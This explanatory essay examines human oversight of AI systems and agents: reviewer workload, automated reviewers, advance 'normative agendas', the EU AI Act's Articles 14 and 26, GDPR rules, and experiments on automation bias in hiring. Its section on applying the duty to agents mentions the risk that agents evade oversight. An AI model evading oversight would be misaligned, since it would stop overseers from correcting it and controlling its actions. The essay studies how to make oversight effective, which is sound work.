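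Software can also make waiting for a human decision less disruptive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes pausing only the risky action and the steps that depend on it, while the agent continues with everything else. An agent that needed permission three minutes into the programmer's meeting could then finish the other files.

The case for involving people in every decision is that they stay familiar with the work and keep seeing failures. If software removes most failures first, overseers may see so few that they stop expecting any. Whether this happens depends on which changes they still review. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and software flags 16 of them along with 49 sound ones. About a quarter of the flagged changes are then faulty, compared with only 4 of the other 935.

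| What the programmer reviews | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without software | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Only what the software flags | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| Only what the software passes | 935 | 4 | 0.4% |

If a reviewer is the last check on changes that the software has passed, she reads about 234 changes for each faulty one and will probably miss some of the four faulty ones. If she handles only the changes that the software flags, she sees faults often, but nobody looks at the four that it missed. She also gets no practice at finding the kinds of error it overlooks.

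An automated reviewer built on a similar model may also miss the same errors as the agent. It might accept the refund-day exchange rate, just as the agent did. Its score on planted errors could then be misleading, because those errors don't come from the agent's assumptions. A fairer test would use mistakes that the agent made and customers later reported. A human backup may not be independent either. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it had blocked.

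Simple rules avoid the problem of shared assumptions. A program could compare every full refund with what the customer paid and stop any that differ. This would have caught the shop's defect if somebody had thought of the rule. Software is the better choice for frequent checks with a definite answer, and it leaves people more time for cases that need judgement.

### Oversight in advance

To set limits and handle exceptions, people have to decide beforehand what the agent should take into account. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of how to do this. In its hypothetical example, an agent manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they ask at short notice. The leader might have approved each refusal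 and still object to the overall pattern.

Baum and colleagues would have her write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision back to her. She then reviews what the agent did over a longer period and revises the agenda. It needn't be complete at the start, since she may realise how much she values time with students only when she sees them getting less of it. She still approves and monitors the agent's work, but the agenda determines when the agent calls on her.

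In its agenda, the shop might say that customers should neither gain nor lose from changes in exchange rates. An agent applying this could choose the purchase-day rate even though the programmer never thought about dates. But the agent might also ignore or misapply the agenda. Baum and colleagues distinguish such failures from a badly written agenda and from careless inspection because different people are at fault in each case. They hold that the person in charge must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, though she may have a good justification or excuse.

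They also acknowledge that a company could write agendas and schedule inspections without changing anything, which they call "oversight theatre". Their framework is meant to make this easier to recognise, but can't prevent it. They would postpone deploying high-risk agents until the software can express the agenda's reasons and exceptions, show whether the agent followed them, and apply revisions promptly.

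Oversight in advance still requires staff. Baum and colleagues insist that organisations treat the time it takes as non-negotiable. Whoever inspects the agent's work also needs the expertise to recognise a bad pattern. An employer could test that expertise with a different kind of planted error, by giving inspectors a week of decisions that each look defensible but together exclude one group of people, and counting how many inspectors notice.

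## Whether legally required human oversight works

Employers can usually choose whether to plant errors or limit how much one person reviews, but the law requires human oversight for some AI systems. The most detailed such law, the European Union's AI Act, requires it for "high-risk" systems. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but software for selecting job applicants is. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recruitment system, which extracts information from CVs, scores applicants against the job description and produces a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision. Suppose a hospital uses such a system to fill nursing jobs. The system scores each applicant out of 100 and proposes rejecting anyone below 60, and a recruiter confirms or changes each proposal.

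Nobody has enforced the oversight duty yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that the rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028. For now, the evidence on whether the duty works comes from its wording, older data protection law and experiments.

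### What Article 14 requires

The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, here the hospital, its deployer. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

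The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it reads some foreign certificates badly, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone who has one |
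| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Realise that a score of 41 may make a good CV look weak |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether 41 means a poor match or missing information |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant whom the system proposes to reject |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Halt it before it sends more rejections |

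The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is the only part of the article that requires people to check every result rather than just be able to.

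Clause (b) names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They find little in the drafting history to explain why legislators chose only this one. A European Parliament opinion had warned that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills, but Article 14 doesn't mention loss of skill or the opposite bias, in which people distrust a system that is more accurate than they are. If a provider tried to satisfy clause (b) by attaching a warning to every score, recruiters might overrule accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones, and some applicants would lose interviews they should have had.

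### What the hospital has to do

The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but many causes of automation bias depend on the hospital. If the hospital gives the recruiter 300 applications in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each, even if the provider adds a warning to the screen.

The main duty on deployers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the later text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

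Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to require deployers, too, to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. On that reading, the hospital would have to do something about the 300 applications. A court could disagree, since the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties.

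### Being able to intervene and catching errors

A system can meet much of Article 14 even if the people overseeing it catch very little. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates the article into checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. A working override button would pass this check even if no operator ever pressed it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that regulators can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, but they can't tell much from this about whether that person can really overrule it.

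Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the duty more strictly. Article 14 says that oversight must be effective, so they argue that a provider's notice about automation bias satisfies clause (b) only if it works. A breach could lead to a substantial fine. Their reading makes the duty much more useful, but also harder to enforce. If the recruiter confirms the rejection of a well-qualified nurse, that doesn't prove automation bias, because she might have rejected the same nurse without seeing a score. To show bias, an investigator would need to examine many of her decisions or run an experiment.

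Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine the conditions in which people worked. If the logs show that the recruiter took four seconds to confirm each of 200 rejections, an expert could reasonably conclude that she hadn't read the CVs. But rejected applicants may take more than six months to notice a pattern, and the hospital may have deleted the logs by then.

A technical standard could specify how much evidence a provider needs. European standards bodies are drafting one on oversight, EN 18229-1, which was still forthcoming in February, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) describes the choice its drafters face as one between simple checklists, which may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources and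 have to fit each setting. Laux and Ruschemeier would have standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They think testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require something so costly for every high-risk system.

The Act also leaves a gap before Article 14 applies, because a provider can decide for itself that a system for a listed use isn't high-risk. It can do so, for example, if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If reviewers tend to follow the system anyway, it will influence decisions without being subject to the rule about automation bias. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines narrow this gap by keeping a system in the high-risk class if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output.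 The gap remains where reviewers can overturn the output but never do.

### Data protection law and rules outside the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person consents.

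The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that most uses of AI probably fall outside the rule because a person is involved, while outsiders may learn very little about what that person does. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) explains that regulators don't count a token review, and that they require the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

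The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan and asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

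The hospital could therefore be making automated decisions even though the recruiter clicks on every one. One way to check is to compare how often she rejects similar applicants when she sees a low score and when she sees no score. If the score makes a large difference, she is relying on it heavily. The share of proposals she confirms is less revealing, because she and the system may often agree for good reasons.

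Similar rules exist outside the EU. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making emphasizes human discretion, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says people's input into AI-supported decisions must be meaningful. These rules raise the same difficulty, since a regulator can't tell whether input is meaningful just by confirming that somebody gave it.

### Green's objection

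Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively (Wilson and colleagues). Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, which called for limits on fully automated decisions and for human discretion. He also argued that the rules do harm by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms, make those algorithms appear legitimate and avoid accountability for the damage.

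Suppose, for example, that an agency won't accept a system that gets more than 5 per cent of cases wrong, and the one it wants gets 10 per cent wrong. The agency assumes that human reviewers will catch 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2 per cent of cases wrong, so it buys the system. But the reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the errors, leaving 7 per cent of cases wrong. If the agency had not counted on the reviewers, it would have rejected the system.

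The reviewers may also add errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that overseers sometimes change outputs that were accurate or fair. In a yes-or-no decision, the share of cases that end up wrong is:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Here *p* is the share of cases that the system gets wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they reverse. If *f* is 3 per cent, the agency gets 9.7 per cent of cases wrong, almost as many as it would without reviewers.

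Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it before relying on their oversight, and submit its case to democratic review. In the example above, it would have to show that reviewers at least halve the error rate, counting the errors they add.

This proposal makes sense if reviewers sometimes fail and an agency can't tell in advance when they will. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite operators who did identify automated systems' errors. That is evidence against the claim that people can't oversee these systems at all, and it gives agencies more reason to find out whether they can in a particular job. The proposal's main weakness is that it barely addresses the alternative. If the agency rejects the system, its own staff will decide the cases, and the agency should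 test them too because they may make more mistakes than the system would.

### Who takes the blame

Formal oversight can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, this one protects the technology and the organisation behind it. If the hospital's system rejects nurses with foreign certificates, the hospital can point out that a recruiter confirmed every rejection.

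Articles 14 and 26 put their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter. That gives her some protection, since the hospital would have to explain why she had 90 seconds for each application. But the hospital can still discipline her, and applicants have few other ways to trace what went wrong. Bauer notes that the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI in February 2025. A revised law on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, will let courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

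Overseers may not feel responsible even when others hold them responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They were probably right about the causal link, because people don't cause a crash by failing to use an option they didn't have. The experiment doesn't show whether giving them a real choice would have prevented more crashes, or whether outsiders would have blamed them less.

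### Experiments with people who oversee decisions

The study closest to the legal duty of human oversight comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

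Someone who chose between two candidates by tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time, so the figure of 55 per cent doesn't indicate blind obedience. More importantly, people followed biased advice as often as fair advice, which means their objections didn't filter out the bias.

One reason may be that each biased recommendation looks defensible on its own, as did each decision by the research-group leader's agent to decline a meeting. An overseer who looks at applicants one at a time can therefore be unable to see the discrimination, even when attentive and free to object.

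The experiment resembles the legal duty in that its participants were human resources and banking professionals who could disagree with the AI, and hiring and credit are both high-risk uses under the Act. But Article 14 also requires that overseers understand the system's limitations. A recruiter who knew that her system favoured men might correct for it, so the result is stronger evidence against adding an uninformed person than against oversight that meets all of the article's requirements. Adding a person did not help in this experiment, but using a fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias over nationality.

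Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for a torn ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer considers this an example of clause (b) failing in exactly the way its drafters anticipated.

The percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of the errors that remained with AI. If clinicians made 100 errors without AI and 44 with it, and 20 of those 44 came from following wrong advice, automation bias would account for 45.5 per cent of the errors even though the AI had prevented more than half of the original errors. The figure shows that trained clinicians do follow wrong advice, which is what clause (b) is about. It doesn't show that they would do better without the AI, or that making them more aware of the bias would reduce it.

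Explaining how a system works may not be enough either. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they were told how it worked. This is relevant to clauses (a) and (c), which depend on overseers using what they know about a system. The article also mentions successes, including UK child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice, and calls on legislators to require tests of human oversight.

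A broader review suggests that oversight is more likely to help when people are better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, examined over a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

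That is a demanding comparison, since a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. It still suggests that a duty to involve people will improve accuracy most where a system is weak, and may reduce it where the system is strong. But average accuracy isn't the purpose of Article 14. The hospital's system could be more accurate than its recruiter overall and still violate the rights of one group of applicants. A reviewer who corrected only that violation would be worth having even if she added a few errors elsewhere.

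### When oversight can be effective

Sterz and colleagues defend human oversight and derive four conditions for it from what they see as its main purpose, reducing risk. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what happens. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and how to reduce it. She needs self-control, which she lacks if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

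They also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. So if the recruiter can't see why the system rejected a nurse, or can't reverse the rejection, she isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent it. This gives a principled answer to the worry about misplaced blame. An organisation that wants to hold its overseers responsible for results must first give them the power, knowledge and working conditions to affect those results.

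Article 14 covers causal power in clauses (d) and (e), and epistemic access mainly in (a) and (c). Clause (b) relates to self-control, but being aware of a bias is only a small part of staying attentive. The article does not address the overseer's intentions. This omission matters in hiring. Sterz and colleagues point out that a recruiter who must prevent unfairness may also have to invite only the best candidates. Her two roles conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add people who appear weaker.

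People who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but this accountability can also discourage them from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has to file a report for every override may let a bad decision stand because she doubts she can justify her objection. The hospital could avoid this by asking her to explain a random sample of all her decisions, including those in which she agreed with the system.

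They also describe a design in which people and AI together made more accurate decisions on certain tasks. The system proposes a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person picks one. Part of the gain came from preventing people from choosing anything outside the set. A high-risk system that worked this way could conflict with clause (d), which requires that overseers be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, even where people would do better without that power.

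Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a possible justification for this, that legislators may accept some human error so that people keep making the decisions. Laux has also proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible, for example by having several people decide together, requiring them to give reasons and letting courts review the outcome. Democracies already use similar safeguards for officials they don't fully trust. These safeguards answer Green better than a training course would, because they don't depend on one recruiter staying alert. But if several people see the same low score, it may sway all of them.

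Oversight can also be valuable for reasons that detection rates don't measure. Suppose the system gives a nurse a score of 41 because she spent three years out of work, and she writes to explain that she was caring for her father. A recruiter can take that into account, but the system may have no way to. Being able to contest a decision in this way matters to applicants even if recruiters are no more accurate on average than the system.

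This argument supports having a recruiter review only the scores that applicants contest, instead of confirming every score. If one applicant in twenty contested the result, the recruiter could spend 20 times as long on each case. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, which makes it easier to object. But an applicant who doesn't know how the hospital treated others can't tell whether it discriminated against her, so complaints wouldn't reveal the kind of bias in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Complaining also wouldn't help applicants unless the recruiter had the power to change the result.

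### Applying the duty to agents

Suppose the hospital replaces its scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, looks up nurses' registrations, writes to applicants for missing documents, books interviews and sends rejections. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes overseers can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does, and that these are hard to achieve with agents.

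Clauses (d) and (e) show the difficulty. The recruiter can reverse a score, but she can't reverse a rejection once the nurse who received it has accepted another job. If she stops the agent halfway through a batch, some applicants will have interviews, some will have rejections and others will have heard nothing. The agent will stop in a "safe state" only if somebody has designed one, for instance by making it hold all its messages until the end of the day.

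*AI Agents Under EU Law* also argues that any standard for Article 14 must deal with the risk that agents will evade oversight, because the text from which language models learn contains many examples of people, organisations and AI systems doing so. It interprets Article 14 as requiring a separate judgement about how much oversight each action needs, and says that no existing software for controlling agents as they run can provide this. It also proposes that providers document how autonomous an agent is and what happens if it doesn't carry out an action. For the hospital, the second item would show how long a message can safely wait for the recruiter.

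The hospital's supplier may not know enough about the agent to explain its limitations to the recruiter. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds such a system is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, in which case the hospital has even less information.

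Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns would come too late to prevent some harms. They think overseeing an agent through an agenda written in advance is arguably in line with Article 14. Article 14 leaves room for this because it requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy. But its first paragraph concerns oversight while the system is in use, so rules that nobody revisited would probably not be enough. The recruiter would still have to receive the difficult cases in time to change them, and be able to stop the agent.

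### From the legal text to a test for recruiters

The hospital could try to reduce Article 14 to a simple statistical rule. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. If ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the shortlist counts as unfair under the rule. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

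The rule also can't work with numbers this small. Seven interviews can't be divided between the two groups more evenly than four and three, so the rule would signal unfairness whatever the hospital did. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men had applied and the selection rates had stayed the same, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 100,000 times. Someone at the hospital should therefore check selection rates over many months of applications, which a recruiter looking at one CV at a time can't do.

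A rule about selection rates tests the system's output. To test the recruiters, the hospital could start with clause (b) and restate it as something it can measure: *When the system wrongly gives a qualified applicant a low score, recruiters reject that applicant at most 10 percentage points more often than they would without seeing a score.*

The hospital would first need applications for which it knows the right answer. It could take old ones and have experienced nurses agree, without seeing any scores, on which applicants deserved an interview. Using old applications also ensures that no real applicant loses a job because of the test. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that many oversight decisions may have no agreed right answer, so the hospital should leave out applicants about whom the nurses disagree. It would then learn little from the test about borderline cases.

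It would next choose qualified applicants to whom the system gave low scores. Twenty recruiters would each judge 20 of these applications, half with the score and half without, and chance would determine which. They would also judge some unqualified applicants, because otherwise a recruiter could pass by inviting everyone. The results might look like this:

| | No score shown | Wrong low score shown |
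|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected | 60 (30%) | 110 (55%) |

The low score raised the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the recruiters clearly fail. The true margin would be wider if the score swayed some recruiters much more than others. The 30 per cent they rejected without seeing a score are ordinary mistakes. Automation bias explains fewer than half of the 110 wrong rejections, but an investigator who looked only at those rejections would have blamed it for all of them.

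At five minutes per application, these 400 judgements would take about 33 hours of recruiters' time. A legislator might hesitate to require that of every small employer, but a provider could run the test once for each version of its system and give deployers the results. The hospital would still have to run a smaller version of the test if its recruiters had much less time than the provider's testers.

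The cheapest response to a failed test would be to warn the recruiter about automation bias, and the hospital could rerun the test to see whether the warning works. Sterz and colleagues describe a more promising change, which is to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion. She would then have to read the CV before seeing the score, and the hospital would have a record of every case in which the score changed her mind.
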